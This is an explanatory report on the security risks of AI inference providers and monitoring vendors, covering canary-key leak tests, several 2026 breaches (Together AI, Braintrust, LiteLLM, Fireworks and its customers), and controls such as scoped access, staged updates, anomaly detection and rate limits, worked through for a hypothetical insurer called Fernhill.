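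Dragos also saw a Chinese AI lab fetch the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The same software also fetched links from customers who used the lab's models only through American hosting companies that resold access.

In another case, Dragos sent a test prompt containing a link, and 24 days later somebody posted the link in a workplace chat. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The Hacker News reports that Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

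### How the providers replied

Reuters reported that Dragos had identified the Chinese lab as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). MiniMax replied on November 24 that its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It said it had disabled this on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign that prompts or responses had gone to third parties.

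That explanation fits the fetched links. It fits less well with Dragos's observation that a program on a different cloud later tried to copy private code repositories named in the prompts, and did so only for that lab's models. Even if MiniMax's account is complete, its monitoring system kept parts of requests whose senders had asked for no retention.

Together AI, another inference provider, published its own disclosure on November 21. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, describes the sequence:

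1. Together AI collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and stored them in a private repository.
2. One of its AI coding agents published a credential for that repository in the company's public code.
3. An intruder found the credential before Together AI removed it, and downloaded the samples.
4. The intruder searched the samples for credentials and tested the ones they found, five of which were Dragos's canaries.

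Together AI said it believed the samples had been deleted and that it had no reason to think the intruder had shared them. It was still checking whether they contained real credentials or personal information. It also made zero data retention the default for new accounts and advised existing customers with sensitive prompts to turn it on. Novita, a third provider, confirmed that it had forwarded some MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service.

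OpenRouter, a company that routes customers' requests to many inference providers, removed three of them based on its own investigations. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's connection for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of these withdrawals were precautionary, that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. By December 1 it had not named the three providers. They may not be the three that Dragos found breached, which Dragos didn't name either.

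### The limits of the experiment

A canary key reveals that someone has read a prompt only if that person uses the key. Someone who copied prompts to train a model, or searched them for business secrets and ignored the keys, would have left no evidence, so three breached providers is a minimum. The results also don't show what share of all AI providers leak, because Dragos chose which services to test and a thief may act only at certain times.

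A fetched link is also weaker evidence than a used AWS key. Security software opens links to check for malware, as MiniMax says its system did, and a model may open one while answering. Someone who tries the key has extracted it from the prompt and knows what it is for.

Dragos said that attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers handled them alongside the test prompts. The inference is reasonable, especially when every test request in a window was stolen, but the canaries can't prove it. Dragos also sells security products, and McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sells tools that keep secrets out of prompts. Together AI confirmed that an intruder had tested five of the canaries, which supports part of the experiment.

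### What a retention promise is worth

If a vendor keeps its promise, a later intruder or court order can reach less stored data. Together AI's advice suggests that the setting would have kept a customer's prompts out of the stolen samples. But the promise can't stop an intruder from copying prompts while the vendor is processing them. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar exposure on November 8, when an intruder on one of the company's servers could have observed live requests, including some running in confidential mode. The flaw was in the software that ran the models, and attestation doesn't check that software for faults.

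The promise also binds only the company that makes it. A request may pass through a router, a reseller and a hosting company before it reaches a model, and McDaniel points out that each can see the entire prompt and response. Fernhill should therefore ask for the name of every company on the route and a separate promise from each.

A privacy setting can also do less than a developer expects. On OpenRouter, turning off training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only keep them. To exclude those too, a developer has to require zero data retention in the request. Fernhill could still lose the benefit of zero data retention by sending full prompts to its monitoring vendor. If the vendor keeps them for 30 days, an intruder can steal them from the vendor even though the model provider deleted its copies at once.

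Fernhill should expect fewer stored copies because of the promise, but should never treat it as a reason to send a working credential. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of those models on its platform to treat any secret they had sent as exposed and to revoke it.

### Testing the promise

Fernhill can run a smaller version of Dragos's experiment on its own vendors:

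1. It opens a cloud account with nothing in it and creates canary keys that have no permissions. ai.rud.is (2026) describes a canary role with a policy that denied every action. Thieves who took its credentials made 25 calls to AWS, all of which failed, while the log recorded what they had tried.
2. It puts each canary in one request only, and records the vendor, the model, the retention setting and the time. The canaries have to go in after redaction, or Fernhill's own redactor will remove them.
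3. It creates some canaries that it records but never sends. If someone uses one of those, the leak is probably at Fernhill.
4. It sends the test requests at irregular times alongside real ones, since a vendor that recognized a test could treat it differently.
5. It watches for at least three months after the last request. In Dragos's experiment, one large American provider was still fetching a link more than two months after the only request that contained it.

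The same method works for a monitoring vendor if Fernhill puts the canaries in traces. That vendor is allowed to keep traces for a time, so the use of a canary shows that someone read the trace and tried the key, but not that the vendor broke its retention promise. Some security products test whether the keys they find work, so Fernhill should ask the vendor about this before it treats a login attempt as theft.

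If Fernhill sends 300 canaries along one route and nobody uses any, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of prompts on that route reach someone who tries the keys in them. This assumes theft is equally likely at any time, but in late October Dragos's attacker copied requests only in short windows. If the 300 canaries are spread over 30 days, they are 2.4 hours apart on average, so a one-hour theft would more often than not fall between two of them.

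A vendor could secretly keep every prompt and still pass this test, as long as it never tried a key. To check for secret copies, Fernhill needs an auditor who can search the vendor's databases, logs and backups for a test prompt that the vendor should have deleted.

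## Limiting what monitoring vendors can do

Redaction and sampling limit what Fernhill's monitoring vendor can read, but many monitoring products can also act inside a customer's systems. So far, Fernhill's vendor only receives traces and can read one folder of the archive. Suppose the vendor now offers a full security package. The standard installation would give it a role that can read all of Fernhill's cloud accounts, a program with administrator rights on each of Fernhill's 200 servers, a key to Fernhill's account with its model provider, and authority to shut down AI agents. Every prompt already passes through the servers of Fernhill's screening vendor. Each of these powers helps with detection but would also help an intruder who took over the vendor.

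### Read access across cloud accounts

With read access, a monitoring product can list a company's servers, folders, permissions and network settings and check them against security rules. It can find a folder that an engineer made public by mistake, even in an account the security team has forgotten. An intruder could use the same access to find the company's weak points. Some roles also let the vendor read stored files. AWS's ready-made "ReadOnlyAccess" policy allows this, while its "SecurityAudit" policy mostly covers settings, which is enough for the product to find a public folder.

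Excessive access of this kind is common. Datadog (2024), a monitoring company, found that 10% of outside vendors' integrations could read all the data in a customer's AWS account or take over the account. In Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), 53% of organizations had outside accounts that could take on critically excessive permissions. Both companies sell products that detect such permissions. The two figures don't show a trend because one counts integrations and the other organizations.

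In April 2026, a break-in at Anodot, which monitors companies' business data for unusual changes, exposed its customers' data. The Record's *Video site Vimeo blames security incident on Anodot breach* (2026) reports that Vimeo, a video hosting company, confirmed that an intruder had reached some of its databases as a result. The databases mainly held technical data and video titles, but the exposed data also included 119,000 email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Vimeo Data Breach*. Vimeo disabled all of Anodot's credentials and removed the connection.

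It is less certain how the intruders got from Anodot to its customers. ShinyHunters, the criminal group behind the theft, claimed to have taken tokens that gave access to the cloud systems of more than a dozen organizations, and Anodot didn't answer The Record's questions. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026), a warning from a retail and hotel industry group, also describes stolen tokens and says most of the thefts targeted data stored with Snowflake. Snowflake confirmed unusual activity affecting a small number of customers, linked it to an outside integration, and said nobody had broken into its own systems.

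### Sensors on servers

A sensor is a monitoring program that runs on a server. Vendors often call it an agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents. With administrator rights, a sensor can record which programs start, which files they open and where they connect. Some sensors run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices. There they can see activity that malicious software hides from ordinary programs, and block it before it takes effect.

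An intruder who controls a sensor can read any file on the server and run any program. The vendor's update system delivers new code to every server, so an intruder who controls it can reach them all without breaking into each one.

The attack on SolarWinds is the best-known malicious case. The company's Orion product monitored networks, and customers often gave it administrator credentials for the machines it monitored. Attackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, broke into the system that built Orion and hid their own code in its updates. SolarWinds signed the updates as genuine, so they passed customers' checks that they came from SolarWinds. The company distributed them from March 2020, and about 18,000 customers installed one. The hidden code waited up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, who then broke into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

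CrowdStrike caused similar exposure by accident. On July 19, 2024, the company sent its Windows sensors a small file of detection rules. The rules expected 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it wasn't supposed to. This mistake would normally crash only the program that made it, but this part of the sensor ran in the kernel, so Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had by then crashed about 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand because they crashed again on restarting.

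Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to run sensor software a version or two behind the latest. That setting didn't cover detection-rule files, which CrowdStrike sent to all customers at once. A policy on vendor updates therefore has to cover rules and settings as well as programs.

### Gateways and stored keys

A gateway is a server that all requests to a model pass through. It gives the security team one record of every prompt and response, including those from applications whose developers forgot to install monitoring. It can also stop an attack before it reaches the model. But an intruder at the gateway can read and change all of this traffic. At Fernhill, the intruder could alter a model's reply so that an agent approves a false claim, and the agent would have no sign that the reply had been altered.

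A gateway usually holds keys to the customer's model providers so that it can forward requests. Evaluation products often hold them too, to run and score tests with models. Braintrust, an evaluation and observability vendor, stored such keys for its customers. On May 4, 2026, it learned that intruders had entered one of its AWS accounts, which probably gave them access to the keys. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust locked the account, replaced its internal credentials and emailed customers the next day. It recommended that all customers replace the organization-wide keys they had stored with it.

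Braintrust confirmed that the incident had affected one customer, and three others reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models. This early count may have been too low, because a thief who sent only a few hundred requests a day could stay within a large customer's normal range. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, which tracks firms' use of online software, told SecurityWeek that each such tool becomes a "credential warehouse." He named Cloudflare, Dropbox and Stripe among the companies whose keys Braintrust had likely stored.

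*Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Braintrust planned to show customers who changed each key and when. This would help customers confirm that they had replaced every key, but it wouldn't make a stolen key less useful.

Thieves want model keys because they can resell the access or use the model's answers to train a copy, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). Datadog recommends giving programs short-lived identities instead of long-lived keys. But nearly half of the organizations using Google's Gemini had long-lived Gemini keys, and 97% of those using Microsoft's equivalent service had left its default long-lived keys available.

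If Fernhill has to give a vendor a model key, it should create one for that vendor alone, limit it to the models the vendor tests, and set a daily spending cap if the provider offers one. Suppose evaluation costs $200 a day and the daily cap is $300. A thief who used the key for three days before anyone noticed could spend at most $900.

### Authority to block

A monitoring product that can shut down an agent may stop it within seconds of the first wrong payment. An intruder who controlled the product could stop every claim and demand money to restart them. Such a product can often exempt agents from the rules too, so the intruder could instead exempt one agent and use it to pay false claims. The exemption might go unnoticed for longer than a shutdown because Fernhill's business would keep running.

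### From a security scanner to Mercor

Even a tool that is only supposed to inspect code can hold dangerous access. Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws. In March 2026, attackers used it to reach LiteLLM, and through LiteLLM they reached Mercor, the supplier of AI training data. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the first two steps, and LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain the next two as they understand them:

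1. In late February, attackers took a privileged token from the system that automates work on Trivy. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some that still worked.
2. On March 19, the attackers used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy add-on to malicious code.
3. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without specifying a version. All steps of the build shared one environment, where the malicious scanner could read the permanent keys for publishing LiteLLM.
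4. On March 24, the attackers used those keys to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* says that these versions appear to have searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. Users of its official packaged server were safe because LiteLLM had pinned every component in it to a specific version.

Mercor, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM (Fortune, 2026; The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). Fortune also mentions unconfirmed claims that the intruders obtained some customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects.

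In August, the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock counted more than 2,500 organizations whose credentials were in the stolen data. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys and found that they still worked nearly five months after the theft.

The scanner needed to read LiteLLM's code but didn't need access to the publishing keys. LiteLLM has since decided to run scans and releases in separate environments and to publish with short-lived credentials.

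### Sending data out

Fernhill can remove the vendor's read access by sending the vendor the data it needs. Once an hour, a program in Fernhill's cloud accounts exports a list of settings and permissions to the collector, which forwards only the approved fields to the vendor. The vendor therefore needs no login or key to Fernhill's accounts. If Vimeo had sent Anodot only daily totals, an intruder at Anodot could have stolen the totals but would have had no token to open Vimeo's databases.

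The vendor then cannot tell whether a quiet period means that nothing happened or that the data stopped arriving. OpenAI (2026) described such a failure in its audit logs. In November 2025, its engineers split one service into several, and one of the new services lacked a setting it needed to publish log entries. A second fault disrupted the monitoring of the log system, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of entries. It opened an incident on February 19, 2026, after customers noticed the problem.

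An alarm on the total volume may not be enough. If one of Fernhill's services sends 2% of its traces and then stops, the daily total falls from 100,000 to 98,000, which could also happen on a slow day. Each service should number its records, so that the collector can detect gaps, and send a short signal every minute to show that it is running. Fernhill also needs a list of the services that should be reporting, because a new service that has never sent a record leaves no gap in the numbers.

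Fernhill can go further and run the vendor's analysis software in its own cloud account, so that only the findings leave the account. It can also run the screening vendor's gateway there. Prompts then stay within Fernhill's systems on their way to the model provider, and the screening vendor no longer needs a model key. But Fernhill has to operate both programs, and an update from either vendor could still contain malicious code.

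Fernhill should therefore restrict the addresses to which this software can connect. The malicious LiteLLM sent stolen secrets to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's, and the malicious Trivy add-on sent them to one that misspelled Aqua's name. A list of approved addresses would have blocked both. The Trivy code could also upload the secrets to a public project on the victim's own GitHub account. Many companies allow connections to GitHub, so Fernhill should allow the analysis software to contact only the address where the vendor receives findings.

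### Separating detection from action

The vendor can detect a problem without having the power to act on it. It sends a request such as "pause agent 41," and Fernhill's policy decision point checks the request against a short list of permitted actions. Fernhill might let the vendor pause up to five agents an hour, for 30 minutes each. Fernhill's staff would decide on anything larger.

If Fernhill runs 200 agents, an intruder at the vendor could pause no more than five at a time. But when a real fault affects all 200, the limit also leaves 195 running until someone at Fernhill responds. Those 195 process about 70 claims a minute, so a ten-minute response lets nearly 700 more claims through. Fernhill can reduce the damage by holding all payments for an hour, though this also delays honest claimants.

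Two people should have to approve any step that Fernhill can't easily reverse, such as deleting logs, canceling every key at once or removing sensors from all servers. At least one of them should work for Fernhill, since an intruder who has taken over the vendor may control several of its employees' accounts. If one person would wrongly approve a convincing request 1 time in 20, two people who judge it independently would both approve it 1 time in 400. If the second trusts the first, the rate stays at 1 in 20. Each approver should therefore use a different source to check the request, for example by reading the server's own log or phoning the engineer who supposedly made it.

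### Access for one task

A vendor sometimes needs deeper access for a few hours, to install its product or repair it. AWS (2025) introduced temporary delegation in November 2025 so that customers would not have to create permanent roles for such jobs. AWS's *IAM temporary delegation* sets out the procedure:

1. The vendor requests specific permissions for a stated time.
2. A Fernhill employee reviews the request and approves it, refuses it or forwards it to an administrator.
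3. The vendor obtains temporary credentials. They can't include any permission that the approver lacks.
4. The credentials expire after the stated time, which can't exceed 12 hours.

The main risk is that a request can include creating a new role, which remains after the credentials expire. AWS requires the vendor to attach a permission boundary, which limits what the role can do, but the person who approves a four-hour installation may still be giving the vendor permanent access. Fernhill should refuse requests that create a role unless the vendor shows that it needs one for continuing work. The feature is available only to Amazon's own products and AWS-approved partners, so Fernhill will have to create and remove temporary roles itself for other vendors.

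### Staged updates

Fernhill should install each sensor update on two servers first, on 20 more the next day, and on the other 178 on the fourth day. A fault like CrowdStrike's would then stop only two servers. Detection rules lose value faster than programs, so Fernhill can move them through the same stages in a few hours. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its rule files in stages and letting customers delay them.

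Waiting before the first stage also protects against some malicious updates. The harmful versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, and Aqua found and contained the March 19 attack on Trivy in about three hours. A company that waited three days before installing new releases would have avoided both. Datadog found that 60% of organizations were running software components released less than 24 hours earlier, and it recommends a waiting period.

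A waiting period wouldn't have protected users of the Trivy add-on, because the attackers kept the old version labels and changed the code behind them. Even a version from 2021 became malicious, and many build systems downloaded it again each time they ran. Aqua advises users to identify the code by its full fingerprint, which changes if the code does. The SolarWinds updates would have passed a fingerprint check, because the attackers added their code before SolarWinds released them. The attackers' code could also have stayed dormant through all of Fernhill's stages.

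Delaying updates leaves known flaws open for longer, and this risk is growing. In Datadog's data, the median cloud service had 4 flaws rated high or critical in February 2026 and 16 in November. Fernhill should let an urgent fix skip the waiting period if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, but still install it on two servers first.

### The package at Fernhill

Fernhill applies these methods to the monitoring vendor's package and the screening vendor's gateway:

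| Power | Before: standard installation | After | What Fernhill loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading cloud accounts | A role that reads settings and files in every account | Fernhill exports settings every hour; the vendor has no role | The vendor misses changes that someone reverses within the hour, and can't look further by itself |
| Sensors | Administrator rights on 200 servers; immediate updates | Administrator rights on the 20 servers that open outsiders' files; staged updates | Detail about programs on the other 180 servers; the newest detection rules for a few hours |
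| Gateway | Prompts pass through the screening vendor's servers | The screening software runs in Fernhill's account | The vendor can't compare prompts across customers as attacks happen |
| Model keys | Both vendors hold one | Neither does; Fernhill's own programs call the models | Engineers' time to run the evaluations |
| Stopping agents | The monitoring vendor can shut down any agent | It can pause five an hour, for 30 minutes each | A fast response to a fault in many agents |
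| Maintenance | A permanent login | Access for one approved task, up to four hours | Repairs wait for an approver |

The monitoring vendor still belongs in Fernhill's high tier, because a malicious sensor update could give an attacker control of 20 servers and any keys on them. Fernhill should keep the payment key off those servers.

### What a weaker monitor misses

Monitoring vendors can fairly object that a product with less access will miss more attacks. The attack through the Trivy add-on is an example. On machines supplied by GitHub, the add-on's malicious code took secrets from the memory of the program running the job. It then ran a normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. A sensor with administrator rights could have recorded one program reading another's memory. Someone checking a list of outgoing connections might also have noticed the theft, but only by spotting the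 misspelled destination name.

Datadog's methods for its 2026 survey also indicate which findings need deep access. Datadog used AWS's activity logs, which a customer can export without installing anything, to find out how employees sign in to AWS. It used data from inside running applications to find out which components they were running. Fernhill can list the components when it builds each application, but the list won't include anything the application loads later.

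The SolarWinds attack provides evidence both for and against limiting what monitoring vendors can do. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the intrusion through a login record showing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. But FireEye also found that the hidden code checked for certain security programs and tried to avoid or disable them. The attackers evidently thought that deep sensors could catch them.

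Some sensors can run outside the kernel and still monitor most of what they could from inside it. In 2019, Apple introduced an interface that lets security products monitor a Mac this way, and Microsoft began testing a similar approach for Windows in 2025. Keeping sensors out of the kernel makes a crash like CrowdStrike's less likely. It protects much less against a malicious update, because a sensor with administrator rights can still read files and run programs.

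Whether extra access is worth granting depends on two risks. Let q be the yearly chance of an attack that only the extra access would catch, and D the damage that catching it would prevent. Let v be the yearly chance that an intruder takes over the vendor, and H the additional harm the access would then allow. The access reduces expected losses if

q × D > v × H

Suppose sensors on all 200 servers would catch an attack that has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost $5 million. They would save an average of $100,000 a year. If the vendor has a 0.5% chance of a takeover in a year, and the sensors would add $30 million to the harm, they would also add $150,000 to expected annual losses. Sensors on only the 20 most exposed servers might provide 70% of the benefit, or $70,000 a year, and add $3 million to the harm, or $15,000 a year in expected losses. On these figures, Fernhill should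 install sensors on only those 20 servers. If the chance of a takeover were below 0.33%, sensors on all 200 would reduce expected losses, but covering only the 20 would remain the better choice unless that chance were below about 0.11%.

Nobody knows v precisely, but Fernhill can test what the extra access helps detect. It can run 40 rehearsed attacks on test servers, once with the standard installation and once with the reduced one. If only the standard installation detects a program reading another's memory, that would justify adding sensors to servers where the attack would expose valuable keys, but not restoring the vendor's access to stored files.

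## Detecting and stopping misuse of a vendor's credentials

Anyone who steals a vendor's credential gets the vendor's access, however narrowly Fernhill has limited it, and the login looks valid. In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, which runs and trains AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers. Some of those customers had given Fireworks keys and data, and then had to work out what the intruders had done with them.

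### The breach at Fireworks

On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had read settings from some customers' evaluation jobs, including keys and tokens customers had stored as secrets. In its first bulletin, Fireworks said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or live requests.

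A second intrusion came through one of Fireworks' suppliers. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud company that housed Fireworks' research machines. The next day, an intruder moved from there into Fireworks' development machines and ran a program on them. The breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

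On November 9, Fireworks reported that the first intrusion had gone further than the company had thought. The intruder had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models. Fireworks found no impact on its inference product, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). Fireworks blames criminals who resell stolen access to AI models, but has not explained how they first obtained its internal credentials.

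### What three customers lost

An intruder used a service provider's credentials to read Uber's cloud files on October 7, the date given in Uber's filing in Iowa (Lilly, 2026, *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*). The files held driver's license images and text extracted from them, such as names, addresses and license numbers, for 149,346 people. The provider told Uber on October 9, and Uber cut its data connections to the provider. Uber has not named the provider, but TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks.

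Uber had built this storage specifically for the provider's work, and its own cloud security team oversaw it. Uber said the team received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials" (Delgado, 2026, *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*). It also said the credentials opened none of its other systems. Separate storage therefore limited the damage, but nobody at Uber noticed the theft until the provider called.

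Notion, which makes note and document software, used Fireworks to classify its users' AI chats for a feature called Insights. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first told Notion on November 2 that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. On November 6, Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved. Notion received the final dataset on November 8 and found chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label identifying their author or workspace.

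Cursor's loss spread furthest from the data it had shared. The company traces the attack in Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks an access key to a storage bucket, a container for files in the cloud. Fireworks exposed the key, and an attacker obtained it.
2. The key was read-only. The attacker used it to copy traces of coding agents, mostly from 2025, that Cursor had permission to use for training models.
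3. A small number of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had not redacted.
4. Those credentials opened some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used. From there the attacker read archived source code, customer support messages and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
5. With a credential from this internal data, the attacker replaced copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for programmers, in the cache from which Cursor delivers extensions.

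According to Cursor's October 29 notice, the malicious extension was online from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 11 hours. At most 5,000 users received it. It tried to open a permanent remote connection to each user's computer. Errors in its code usually prevented that, but it still sent the attacker details of the machine and left behind programs that kept running after the user uninstalled the extension.

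All three losses became public after Fireworks' October 6 discovery, but no company has confirmed that a single intrusion caused them. Cursor doesn't say when its key was stolen, and Notion doesn't say which of the October intrusions exposed its chats.

### Where Cursor's chain could have broken

| Link | Control | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker obtained Cursor's key | A short-lived token instead of a key | Likely, if the attacker found an old copy; unlikely, if the attacker could request new tokens from inside Fireworks |
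| The key worked for the attacker | A rule that accepts only Fireworks' registered addresses | Uncertain; Cursor hasn't said where the requests came from |
| The bucket still held traces from 2025 | Deletion after each training project | Certain for every trace that Cursor had deleted |
| Some traces contained credentials | Redaction before sharing | Almost certain if the redactor caught them all; one miss could have been enough |
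| The credentials opened internal tools | A check on the device and network, besides the credential | Likely, unless the attacker also controlled an approved device |
| One credential could change the extension cache | A comparison of each cached file with the original | Almost certain, if the attacker couldn't also change the original |

The comparison in the last row would have worked because Open VSX, the public marketplace that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never had the malicious copies. If 5,000 users had downloaded the extension at an even rate over 11 hours, even a check after publication, with Cursor comparing the cache to Open VSX every five minutes and removing mismatches immediately, would have reduced that number to fewer than 40.

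Cursor has since expanded network restrictions across its service providers where possible. These restrictions might not stop someone like the October 24 intruder, who was working from Fireworks' own machines.

Deletion is the control with the most certain effect for Uber and Notion. If Uber's provider only had to extract text from the images, Uber could have deleted each image and its text from the shared storage after collecting the result. An intruder on October 7 would then have found only recent files. A network check or an alert on unusual read activity might also have stopped the theft, but Uber hasn't published where the requests came from or how fast the intruder copied the files.

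### Recognizing a stranger with a valid login

Behavior-based detection compares an account's current activity with its usual activity. It can catch a thief who uses a valid credential, as long as the thief behaves differently from the vendor.

Suppose Fernhill hires a fourth vendor to score old claims for accuracy. Each weekday the vendor reads a random sample of 20,000 traces (4 gigabytes) from across the archive, so Fernhill can't limit the vendor's access to one folder. Every request goes through a gateway that Fernhill runs in its own cloud account. The gateway fetches the trace, decrypts it and passes it to the vendor.

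Fernhill should keep its own access log. For each request, the gateway records the time, the credential, the network address, the trace number, the size and whether it allowed the request. At 200 bytes a line, the log grows by 4 megabytes a day, so Fernhill can keep it for years. Many cloud storage services don't record individual file reads unless the customer turns that on, and a customer that does so only after a theft has no record of earlier reads.

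Fernhill can also use the log to answer the first question after a theft, which is whose data the intruder read. But the log covers only reads through the gateway. For copies already in the vendor's systems, Fernhill, like Notion, would have to wait for the vendor's list.

After a month, Fernhill can describe the vendor's normal behavior and set rules around it:

| Measure | Normal | Alert an engineer | Refuse automatically |
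|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly volume | Up to 0.8 GB | Over 0.9 GB | Over 1 GB |
| Daily volume | 4 GB | Over 4.5 GB | Over 5 GB |
| Hours | Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Any request at another time | Never; the vendor sometimes reruns failed jobs at night |
| Network | Two registered addresses | Any attempt from elsewhere | Any attempt from elsewhere |
| Choice of traces | Spread across 100 folders | More than half of an hour's reads from one folder | Anything except traces |
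| Refused requests | Fewer than 5 an hour | 20 or more an hour | Already refused |

Refused requests are worth counting because an intruder who doesn't know the access rules will trigger refusals. METR (2026) describes an incident in which someone misused a key to a partner company's AI models. METR's usage dashboard did not show all users when the partner was refusing requests for exceeding a rate limit. Staff traced the misuse to a researcher's compromised machine only after they recognized that a large increase in usage wasn't part of an evaluation. A company that runs large, irregular jobs should therefore keep a calendar of them, so that whoever receives an alert can check within minutes whether a planned job caused it.

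The normal range can also be wrong. If an intruder is already using the credential during the first month, Fernhill will record the intruder's activity as normal. Fernhill should therefore ask the vendor to check the figures against its own job records. The vendor's legitimate use also changes. For example, claims may double after a hailstorm, and the vendor may need a larger sample to score them.

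A thief who reads 500 extra traces a day from a registered address, during working hours, adds 2.5% to the vendor's volume and would set off none of these alerts, yet would collect 50,000 traces in 100 days. Fernhill could catch this by comparing its log with the vendor's list of scored traces once a week, because the extra traces would be in the log but not on the list. An intruder who controlled the vendor's job system could add them to the list, but somebody at the vendor might then notice scores that nobody had ordered.

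### Why most alerts are false

Misuse is so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Let p be the share of checks that take place during misuse, d the chance that the detector flags such a check, and f the chance that it flags an ordinary one. The share of alerts that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Fernhill has 12 vendor connections and checks each one hourly, for a total of 105,120 checks a year. Suppose an intruder uses one connection for ten hours that year. If the detector flags 90% of hours with misuse and 1% of ordinary hours, it produces 9 real alerts and about 1,051 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real.

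At about three alerts a day and 15 minutes each, investigations would take up about 45 minutes of an engineer's day, and nearly all of them would find an innocent explanation. After months of this, people start closing alerts unread. Microsoft's staff made a similar mistake when they dismissed their scanner's correct warning about the exposed storage link.

Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alerts. Suppose one detector checks volume and another checks which traces are accessed, and each has the error rates above. If their errors are independent, both flag an ordinary hour 1 time in 10,000 and an hour of misuse 81% of the time. Fernhill would then get about 8 real alerts and 11 false ones, so more than 40% would be real.

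The two detectors' errors are rarely that independent. A vendor that reruns a failed job may read at twice its usual rate and take everything from one folder, which sets off both detectors for an innocent reason. A rule that requires both alerts would also miss a thief who copied a random sample at high speed. Fernhill can wake an engineer at night only when both detectors fire and leave single alerts for the next morning, but the hard limits then have to contain any loss overnight.

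The real alerts also come in a cluster. All nine in the first example come from one theft, and an engineer has to recognize only one of them to detect the theft. If the alert screen groups alerts by vendor, nine alerts within ten hours will stand out, because that connection averages one every four days.

### Rate limits as a cap on losses

Limiting how fast a vendor's credentials can read data limits the loss even when every alert fails. If the limit is L gigabytes an hour and an intruder keeps access for T hours, the intruder can read at most L × T gigabytes, or the whole store if it holds less than that.

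If an intruder steals the scoring vendor's credential on the day the vendor discovers the break-in, Fernhill might hear nothing for three days, as long as it took from Fireworks' discovery to the warning Uber received. With a transfer limit of 1 gigabyte an hour, the intruder could take 72 gigabytes in that time, or 3.6% of Fernhill's 2-terabyte archive. With no limit and a connection that carries 1 gigabyte a second, the intruder could take the whole archive in about 33 minutes.

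Fireworks contacted Notion 27 days after the first discovery. The second column of losses uses this 27-day interval, although Notion's data may have leaked only on October 24.

| Limit | Loss in 3 days | Loss in 27 days |
|---|---|---|
| None, at 1 GB a second | Everything, in 33 minutes | Everything, in 33 minutes |
| 1 GB an hour | 72 GB (3.6%) | 648 GB (32.4%) |
| 1 GB an hour and 5 GB a day | 15 GB (0.75%) | 135 GB (6.75%) |

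The daily limit has little effect on the vendor's normal work, which reads 4 gigabytes a day, but it does slow unusual jobs. If the vendor discovered an error in its scoring and had to repeat 20 days of work, reading the 80 gigabytes would take 16 days. Fernhill can raise the limit for that job until a set date, with a named engineer's approval.

A limit measured only in gigabytes does little to protect small records. If each of Uber's license images took up 1 megabyte, copying all 149,346 at 1 gigabyte an hour would have taken more than six days, and Uber cut the connection about two days after the intruder got in. But if the extracted text took up 1 kilobyte per person, copying all of it at that rate would have taken about nine minutes. Fernhill should therefore also count records. Its gateway can limit the vendor to 5,000 traces or 1 gigabyte an hour, whichever it reaches first.

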